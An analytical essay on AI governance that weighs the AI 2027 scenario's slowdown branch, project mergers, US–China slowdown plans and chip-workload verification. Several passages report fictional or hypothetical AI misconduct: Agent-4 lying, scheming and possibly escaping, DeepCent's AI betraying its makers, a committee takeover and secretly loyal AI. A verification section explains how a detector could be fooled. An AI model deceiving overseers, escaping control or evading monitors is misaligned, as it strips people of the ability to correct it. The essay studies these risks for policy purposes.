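OpenBrain votes to slow down, exposes Agent-4 and builds Safer-1 before the merger. Safer-2, in January, is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so these steps set OpenBrain back roughly three months. DeepCent was two months behind, and American cyberattacks slow it by about 25%, so two months of work takes it about 2.7 months. OpenBrain's delay is slightly longer than that, so DeepCent catches up.

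The merger matters more for what happens next. Suppose two projects advance at the same speed if they have equally good AI and the same computing power for capability research. DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI computing power. The table shows how much computing power OpenBrain would have left for capability research if it moved some of its chips to alignment.

| Share of OpenBrain's chips used for capability research | Share of world computing power, without the merger | Share of world computing power, with the merger |
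|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 12% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 10% |

The merger would let OpenBrain give up four-fifths of its capability research, rather than half, before it fell to DeepCent's level. The computing power it could spare for alignment would rise from 10% of the world's total to 40%. This is the best argument for merging as a way to slow down, because the project could put most of its resources into safety without losing its lead.

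OpenBrain soon stops using the margin that way. Between November and February, its research speeds up from 20 times the human pace to 200 times. The AI Futures Project's summary dates superintelligence to the end of 2027 in the main scenario, so the slowdown branch delays it by only about four months. In the opening example, AI would take 24 months to become dangerous at today's pace. At very high research speeds, a four-month delay is enough in that example only if AI speeds up about five-sixths of each alignment cycle.

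Extra chips also help less than the table implies. In February OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, but its research is only a third faster. By then American cyberattacks are slowing China by 40%. If that loss isn't already included in the difference in research speed, the cyberattacks add more to OpenBrain's lead than its faster research does. A government could carry out such attacks without merging any projects.

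### Whether alignment could succeed without it

The steps that matter most for alignment do not require a merger. OpenBrain hires its first outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and switches to readable reasoning while its American competitors are still independent. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the better training method might mean devoting 40% of the computing budget to alignment instead of 1%. OpenBrain could have done this alone, since it would have had 12% of the world's computing power left for capability research, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

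That is a thin margin for a company that has just lost its lead. The merger gives OpenBrain room to make mistakes and probably brings in some of the extra researchers. It also stops five other American companies from racing ahead with unsafe models of their own, though a law could do that too. In July 2027, four months before the merger, the trailing companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the president's support. So in the story, at least for the companies that later merge with OpenBrain, common limits were an option before a merger was.

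The branch relies on luck at least as much as on consolidation. The authors think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming. The committee would have been tied if one member of the majority had changed sides. OpenBrain has Agent-4 help train Safer-1 despite having good reason by then to distrust Agent-4, and nothing goes wrong. Agent-4 also never tries to escape. The authors think an attempt was less likely, but they list reasons why a system in its position might try, including that it might struggle to align a successor to itself.

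China's weakness also helps. DeepCent's leaders suspect that their own model is misaligned, but they have no lead that would let them slow down. They choose an alignment method that is supposed to delay them only a little, and it fails. Their AI then betrays them for little in return, because its goals involve neither China nor the Earth. A DeepCent model that served the Chinese government would have demanded more, and might have refused any treaty that left America in charge.

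DeepCent is also a merged project. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, and by the following year it has concentrated its best researchers and nearly all of its computing power in one organisation. Consolidation doesn't give DeepCent time to solve alignment, because its rival is ahead. It also doesn't help DeepCent choose a good alignment method, because everyone involved in the decision thinks the chosen method will work and there is no second Chinese project to show that it doesn't.

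### Criticism of the branch and the authors' answer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a largely admiring critique soon after the scenario appeared. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". In an 80,000 Hours video about the scenario, a critic objected mainly to how easily alignment succeeds. The critic said that people slow down a little, use AI to solve the problem, and it "just works", and compared this to a fantasy story.

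Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, concedes most of this. He said the team assumed an acceptable outcome and then looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly lead to it. He called the result "not a safe plan" and said that it shows humanity getting quite lucky, and that things could go badly wrong at every point. He would rather aim for domestic regulation and international agreements, an approach the AI Futures Project later developed in its Plan A.

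This answer rebuts the charge that the authors are naive, but it also limits what anyone can learn from the branch. Because they assumed a good outcome, the success of Safer-2 is no evidence that three months of work would be enough. The story is more useful as a list of things that would have to go right. Kokotajlo's short explanation of the branch mentions the lead, the few months of slowdown and the safety research, but not the merger. Someone who hopes to use a lead for safety work also needs everything else on the list to go right, except the merger, which they would need only if the lead ran out before the work was finished.

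### Whether slowing down takes one project

Merging generally makes a slowdown easier to coordinate, because separate companies each need confidence that all their rivals will slow down too. A merged project can slow down with one decision, without having to verify that its former competitors have stopped. Its researchers can also share any failure they find with everyone at once.

The other half of the case for merging is computing power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the research group Forethought, explains how going faster now could let America go slower later. If pooling computing power speeds up the merged project, its lead over China grows, giving it more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is most valuable.

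But a single decision-maker can decide not to stop. The same committee votes to carry on in the race ending, and the merged OpenBrain refuses to give its own alignment team more time in April. Forethought warns that merging might even make a pause less likely. A government that justifies the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. Teams inside the project may also race one another.

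The lead might not grow at all. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. That would slow capabilities, which is partly the aim, but nobody could choose when the slowdown happened. China might also respond by merging its own projects or by trying to slow America down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. In *AI 2027*, China has already merged its projects when OpenBrain absorbs its rivals, so the story leaves out a response that could cancel the benefit. It does include a more dangerous response, in which China comes to fear an insurmountable American lead and considers going to war to prevent it.

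The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. It would also be a more attractive target, and thieves might strike earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought thinks a merger might do more to keep models away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest reason to try. If China stole the merged project's best model, the lead that justified the merger would mostly disappear.

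### Finding errors

Independent projects can check one another. Forethought points out that competitors have the expertise and the incentive to expose a company's mistakes. They also publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and they may build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove those incentives along with the pressure to cut corners.

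In iterative alignment, merging projects leaves fewer independent teams to find flaws in a method, but also fewer projects that could launch a catastrophically misaligned system. Suppose each of four independent teams has a 50% chance of finding a hidden flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 94%, compared with 50% for a single team, although a larger team would presumably do better. Now suppose each of four projects has a 10% chance of launching a catastrophically misaligned system. The chance that at least one does so is about 34%, compared with 10% for a single project. Real teams share methods and blind spots, so both differences are smaller than these figures suggest.

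Having more projects therefore helps find errors but makes it harder to contain all of them. Multiple projects are safest when one project's discovery of an error can stop the others, which requires either a regulator that can halt them all or a firm agreement among them.

OpenBrain partly avoids the loss of outside checks by bringing in critics. These outside researchers add expertise and reduce groupthink, and people from many schools of thought work on Safer-2. A real merger could also bring in critics. In the scenario, however, the researchers work for the project they are checking, and the committee can overrule them. By April they can no longer judge the AI's work themselves, and the West has no independent project of comparable ability to examine Safer-4.

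### Who controls the result

Solving alignment in a merged project doesn't settle whom the AI obeys. In the slowdown branch, the superintelligence is aligned to a small group of executives and officials, and gives them power over humanity's future. The AI Futures Project calls this a "committee takeover".

The full committee must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behaviour, and every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the models, so nobody can secretly use superintelligent advice to plot against the other members. These rules protect the members from each other much better than they protect people outside the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible either that the committee eventually hands power back to democratic institutions or that it keeps power indefinitely.

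Forethought considers such concentration of power the strongest objection to merging. With a single project, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, because no competitor would be pushing to sell it. The project and the government would depend on each other more closely. Someone inside could also more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to a few people, since there would be fewer independent experts to discover it. Rules could reduce these dangers, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a monopoly doesn't need to offer access to survive, as competitors do, so it could withdraw access by changing its policy. A project with enormous power might also ignore the rules.

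Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on how dangerous misaligned AI is. Forethought puts the chance that misalignment leads to catastrophe below 10%, which makes a dictatorship look relatively more threatening. The AI Futures Project's hypothetical assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% with no slowdown. Someone who believed that figure could reasonably accept much more concentration of power in exchange for a real reduction in the risk. They would still need evidence that the merged project would use its position to slow down, but OpenBrain mostly uses its position to speed up.

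### When common limits would buy the same time

Separate projects can gain as much time as a merged one if the delay that alignment needs is shorter than America's lead over China. They then need to be sure only that no American competitor will overtake them while they hold back. A law that limits all of them can provide this, as long as officials can detect a breach and stop it within days. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. The companies would keep competing for customers and checking one another's work.

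On the story's figures, common limits would also be enough if OpenBrain gave up no more than half of its capability research, because it would still have at least as much computing power for that research as DeepCent. If it had to give up between half and four-fifths, only the merged project could keep pace. A 15% cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose would leave even the merged project with 7.5% of the world's computing power for capability research, slightly less than DeepCent could use. These shares come from a scenario written in 2025, so the thresholds are examples, not current estimates.

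The comparison also assumes that alignment work can use the extra chips. If it needs calendar time instead, a legal limit that gives researchers the same number of months does as much good. If it needs more chips, governments could pool some for safety research and leave the projects separate. Forethought describes another partial merger, in which a central project does only pretraining and safety testing and gives several companies access to models nearly as capable as its best.

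Merging looks more necessary when one company is far ahead and can absorb the rest, as OpenBrain can. AI 2027 places OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it. In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, first place in one independent ranking passed from Google to Anthropic within three weeks. A merger between equals would take longer to negotiate because the companies would have to agree on whose models, safety methods and leaders to keep, and the delay would reduce the lead they were trying to protect. Common limits can start while the companies remain separate, and the government could still merge them later if the lead began to run out.

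Once the necessary delay exceeds the American lead, limits shared only by American developers are no longer enough. Merging the American projects helps only to the extent that the extra computing power can outweigh China's response. The remaining way to consolidate is to include China. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments could develop AGI together, though Forethought does not currently plan to continue that work. A joint project would remove the rivalry that drives OpenBrain's decision in April, but its members would have to trust each other with control of the same AI, which requires more trust than agreeing to slow down separately.

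## International agreements to slow down together

On 30 November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small", and most of the choices he described were for American companies and lawmakers to make. Lifland, who thinks alignment needs many years, replied the next day that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so China would probably have to slow down too.

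Lifland inferred that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough, but Amodei never says so. Amodei supports talks with China as long as America keeps its export controls, but he says little about such talks in his November essay. He rejects a pause, whereas Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause.

### Whether alignment needs months or years

Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. His argument is a good reason to think care reduces the risk, but it doesn't show how long careful work takes. In September he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure.

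Kokotajlo gives fuller reasons for the other side in an 80,000 Hours interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A misaligned model may hide its failures until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot count on tests to reveal them. Developers may also change methods several times between today's models and superintelligence, and may have to stop and redo work after some of those changes. Safer models may also take longer to train.

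These are good arguments that a few months will not be enough. The further claim that alignment would take "many years" rests mostly on a judgment about how hard it is. Kokotajlo suspects that even a decade would be too short if only people did the research, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish in a few years. That assumes developers can already align AI researchers, and they need much of the extra time to learn how to do that.

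In the opening model, the delay only restores the alignment cycles that developers would have had at today's pace, so it can't exceed the 24 months that AI would take to become dangerous at that pace. Someone who wants a much longer delay must think that today's pace would be too fast too, and so disagrees with Amodei about more than the effects of automated research.

Amodei's figure of a year or two is a problem for a purely domestic plan because it is longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead (4 to 8 months) and at or beyond the top of his own (6 to 12 months). Even if he is right about alignment, America would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down.

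### How far ahead America is

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) similarly estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause, citing a comparison of countries' models by Artificial Analysis. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but describes Chinese developers as "not far behind" in model intelligence.

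A common measure of such a lead is the time between an American model reaching a benchmark score and a Chinese model first matching it. The result depends on the benchmark, and models with equal scores can differ greatly on real work, as Epoch AI's tests showed. The measure also leaves out stronger models that American companies reportedly haven't released, so the real lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back models too. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, a lead of four to eight months means that American models can complete tasks roughly two to five times as long as those Chinese models can complete.

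America's lead over China could shrink quickly. A Chinese developer that starts from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, does not have to repeat the work that went into it. If spies stole the weights of America's best model, China would immediately have the same model, though it would still need enough chips to run it and the knowledge to improve it. Automated research would also let a developer that is behind make the same progress in fewer months.

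But slowing American companies would give Chinese companies less to copy, so the Project expects an American halt to extend the American lead to about a year.

### Gaining time with export controls

America can also lengthen its lead by limiting China's access to chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers came to treat chips as the chokepoint for slowing China. But Chinese developers could still use Nvidia chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

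A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

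Such controls could give America much more time to slow down. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after 24 more months of American progress at today's pace, and China is six months behind. If China keeps up today's pace, it reaches that point in 30 months, so America can take six extra months and still get there no later than China. If controls halve China's pace, China needs 60 months, and America can take 36 extra months. This extra time keeps growing for as long as the controls work, whereas the six-month lead is fixed.

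Thirty-six months is probably far too optimistic, because one company's release schedule is a poor measure of a whole country's progress and Chinese chipmakers would have five years to improve. Still, the example may explain why Amodei can hope for so much from domestic measures. His plan combines them with restrictions on China, and those restrictions might provide most of the time gained.

Controls also have to work despite smuggling. Nvidia has a tool that checks where its chips are, intended for cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in the wrong country but not which building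 it is in.

Critics think controls make an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's rivalry with China, including its efforts to slow Chinese companies, has hindered progress towards an international safety framework. China has reason to doubt an American offer of mutual restraint if America is already trying to slow Chinese companies but not its own.

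But a country that is losing a race has more to gain from stopping it. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, makes this point about China, which would be better off with an enforced tie. Chip controls strengthen China's incentive to agree and give America something to trade. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the controls over time and give inspectors more factories to watch. The controls therefore help diplomacy most if America uses them to get an agreement soon.

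### Plan A: rising together under a shared ceiling

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes the agreement the Project prefers. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

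The deal limits how capable AI may become. Both countries raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below it. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at about the level of the best human experts. They then use huge numbers of these AIs for alignment research, inside data centres designed to contain them even if they are misaligned. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

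Each country regulates its own companies, and the other can check that it does. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides audit. Other countries join later in exchange for access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes making AI research public, so that anyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. If one country disliked what another was doing, the two countries would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

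*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reproduces a passage in which researchers find a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. This would be very valuable commercially, but it would undermine developers' safety cases, which depend on testing a model before deployment, if the model picked up new abilities afterwards. Because the research is public, people around the world can argue about whether to restrict it before anyone uses it.

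Iterative alignment would work well under such a deal, because developers would still build a series of increasingly capable models and could all learn from any company's failure. A gradually rising ceiling also addresses Belrose's objections to a long halt.

Timing is a bigger problem. The Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher two years before the deal in their scenario, unless somebody deliberately slows down. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take another one to two years to prepare. The Project chose 2029 for the deal to make the story concrete and would like a similar one much sooner, but a deal early enough to matter would probably have to begin with much cruder checks.

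### Plan S: stopping before superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed stopping progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment takes, potentially decades, while people keep using existing AI. The Project calls a shutdown like this Plan S.

The proposed agreement mainly limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would ban even a repeat of that run.

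Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. If each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 chips need about two weeks to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Someone with 16 chips could therefore secretly exceed the lower limit but would struggle to exceed the upper one.

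Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one 81 times larger does today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

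An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that kept working towards superintelligence, and could go as far as disrupting that work.

Researchers could do much less model-building than under Plan A. They could study existing models and train smaller ones, but inspectors would check that mid-sized runs used only approved methods and would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. Alignment researchers invent training methods too, so they would need a quick way to get new ones approved. They would also have no new frontier model on which to test whether their lessons carried over.

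Scher and colleagues have little trust in iterative alignment. They say nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the world has to stop well short of that point. They consider relying on AI to do the alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help.

Their plan is also becoming outdated. They wanted to stop before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research, so an agreement signed now would probably need the more invasive controls they hoped to avoid.

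### Plan B: slowing down without China

If China refuses a deal and seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would fall back on Plan B. American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China, while America tried to slow China down.

| | Plan A | Plan S | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and bans on some research | The slowest pace that keeps America ahead |
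| Who is bound | The United States and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | American developers |
| Verification | Audited data centres and public research | Monitored chips, inspectors, interviews and intelligence | None agreed with China |
| Enforcement | National regulators, and destruction of new data centres if the deal collapses | Sanctions, then disruption of forbidden projects | American rules, and measures to hinder China |
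| Duration | About a decade, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Potentially decades | As long as the lead lasts |
| Model-building left for iteration | New generations up to the ceiling | Existing models and smaller new ones | New generations at a slower pace |

Plan B needs nothing from China, so it is the natural plan for people who think an agreement is impossible. How long it lasts depends on how well America can hinder China. Export controls are the mildest method. In AI 2027, America also uses cyberattacks, which could bring the two countries closer to war and would make later talks much harder.

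Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause but wants careful companies to be ready to use their lead well if there isn't one. They would wait until the last moment before a careless rival could overtake them, then use that lead to do alignment research with AIs that are close to superintelligence. He calls this plan dangerous but can't think of a better one if there is no global pause. He criticises people who want companies to stop unilaterally but have no plan for what happens if everyone else continues.

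Lifland has such a plan, but he would have America pause immediately, so every month of talks would use up a month of the lead that Plan B would need if the talks failed. If the lead were six months and the talks failed after five, American companies would have one month left for the most dangerous part of the work. Pausing first might still be worthwhile, because it would show China that America was serious, and slower American progress would slow China as well. But the government would have to set a deadline for the talks and be willing to keep to it.

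### Whether an agreement requires a merger

Neither Plan A nor Plan S requires companies or countries to merge their AI projects. Plan A instead lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Both plans concentrate chips in monitored places, but the owners can keep using them for permitted work. The two governments would still need binding joint control over the rules and the chip supply, which is a lot to ask of rivals.

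Plan S might end with something closer to a merger, since one suggested condition for lifting its limits is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

A commentary from LawAI describes a full merger, in which the United States and China build one base model in a joint lab. Each country adapts its own version to its politics and values, and they split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. A merger would remove the race, but each country would have to accept that the other helped to build its most important technology, whereas Plans A and S only require the countries to let each other inspect their AI work.

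### Checking what the other side's chips are doing

Countries deciding whether to keep a slowdown agreement face the same choice as the companies in the earlier race game, so each needs to know quickly if the other cheats. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes checks a country can carry out alone from those that need the other side's cooperation. A country can use satellites and spies to look for large data centres without permission, but it needs inspectors or instruments on site to find out whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers.

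Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes a small group of engineers working on this technology. One promising method measures the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from a chip that was idle, training a model or running one. He built a detector using only examples of permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when he used five tricks to disguise it. When he alternated training with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

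The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 triggered false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They could choose to respond only when many chips triggered alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips. A worse weakness is that an operator can teach the detector to treat training as normal by secretly training a model during the initial recording, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording.

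Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that pausing training by treaty today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could run again. Governments are much more likely to accept a slowdown that leaves AI services running, so verification research may do more to make an agreement possible than further statements of concern.

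It would also be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox cite the Project's estimates of a few billion dollars for the first equipment and 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre after that.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Around the time of Xi's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded this in a footnote to his November essay.

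A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, and its staff would get to know their counterparts. But it would not slow anyone's AI development, and Trump ruled out slowing American development that same month.

Official Chinese sources are expressing more concern about AI. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative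 Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

China's warnings about racing weaken the claim that it would never discuss a slowdown, but warnings are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an interest in telling the leader that racing is dangerous. An offer to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%.

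### Cheating with hidden chips

The most obvious way to cheat is to hide chips. Alexander reports the Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge data centres and sales records lead to many of the rest. Scher and colleagues also insist on finding old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total.

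The Project calculates that a project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's formula, in which software progress depends on both research labour and computing power, gives a rough check. If a country could do the necessary research in one year with all its chips, it would need about 6.6 years with 1.5% of them and the same amount of research labour. It would need about 67 years if AIs running on the hidden chips did all the research. The Project's figure is between the two, so it is plausible but not very reliable.

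Public research makes the estimate less reliable, because a secret project could use every published idea without revealing its own. The continual-learning breakthrough in the scenario would be "a huge gift" to a secret project. Plan A's regulators try to limit this by steering companies towards progress that comes from larger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot copy. Plan S bans the research instead. This protects better against hidden chips, but it gives up the openness that would help alignment researchers everywhere learn from one another.

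A government could also leave the agreement. The New START nuclear treaty broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo thinks that if an AI agreement ended after chips had accumulated for years, countries might race again with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Under Plan A, if the deal ended, countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since it began, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This would remove much of the reward for leaving, but governments would have to be willing to destroy very valuable property during a crisis.

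### A slowdown without an end, and its costs

Martin sees fatalism in the industry, a belief that an indefinite pause is impractical because if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. Plan A partly accepts this. Alexander argues for finishing the work within a decade or two because of the risks of collapse, hidden projects and ever-cheaper computing. The rising ceiling also keeps the agreement moving towards an end.

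The objection applies more strongly to Plan S, whose suggested exit conditions include years of demonstrated success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. Some experts may never be satisfied, and if both governments had to agree to lift the limits, either could keep them in place for other reasons. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders could always end a long halt early, whereas a halt designed to be short might not give researchers enough time. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

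Governments would also need new powers to enforce these limits. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares chip controls to the regulation of drug factories, which burdens manufacturers and hardly affects anyone else. The comparison suits Plan A, which mainly regulates data centres and chipmakers, but it suits Plan S less well because governments would also monitor what individual researchers work on.

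Delay can also harm people. In September Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a long halt at today's capabilities could lead to many preventable deaths.

The Project replies that Plan A would hardly feel slow. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and AI at the level of top experts cures diseases while superintelligence is delayed. These figures are the Project's own, but the basic point does not depend on them, because models below the ceiling could still do a great deal of medical research. Plan S would give up much more, though it allows narrow AI for particular uses.

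Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.
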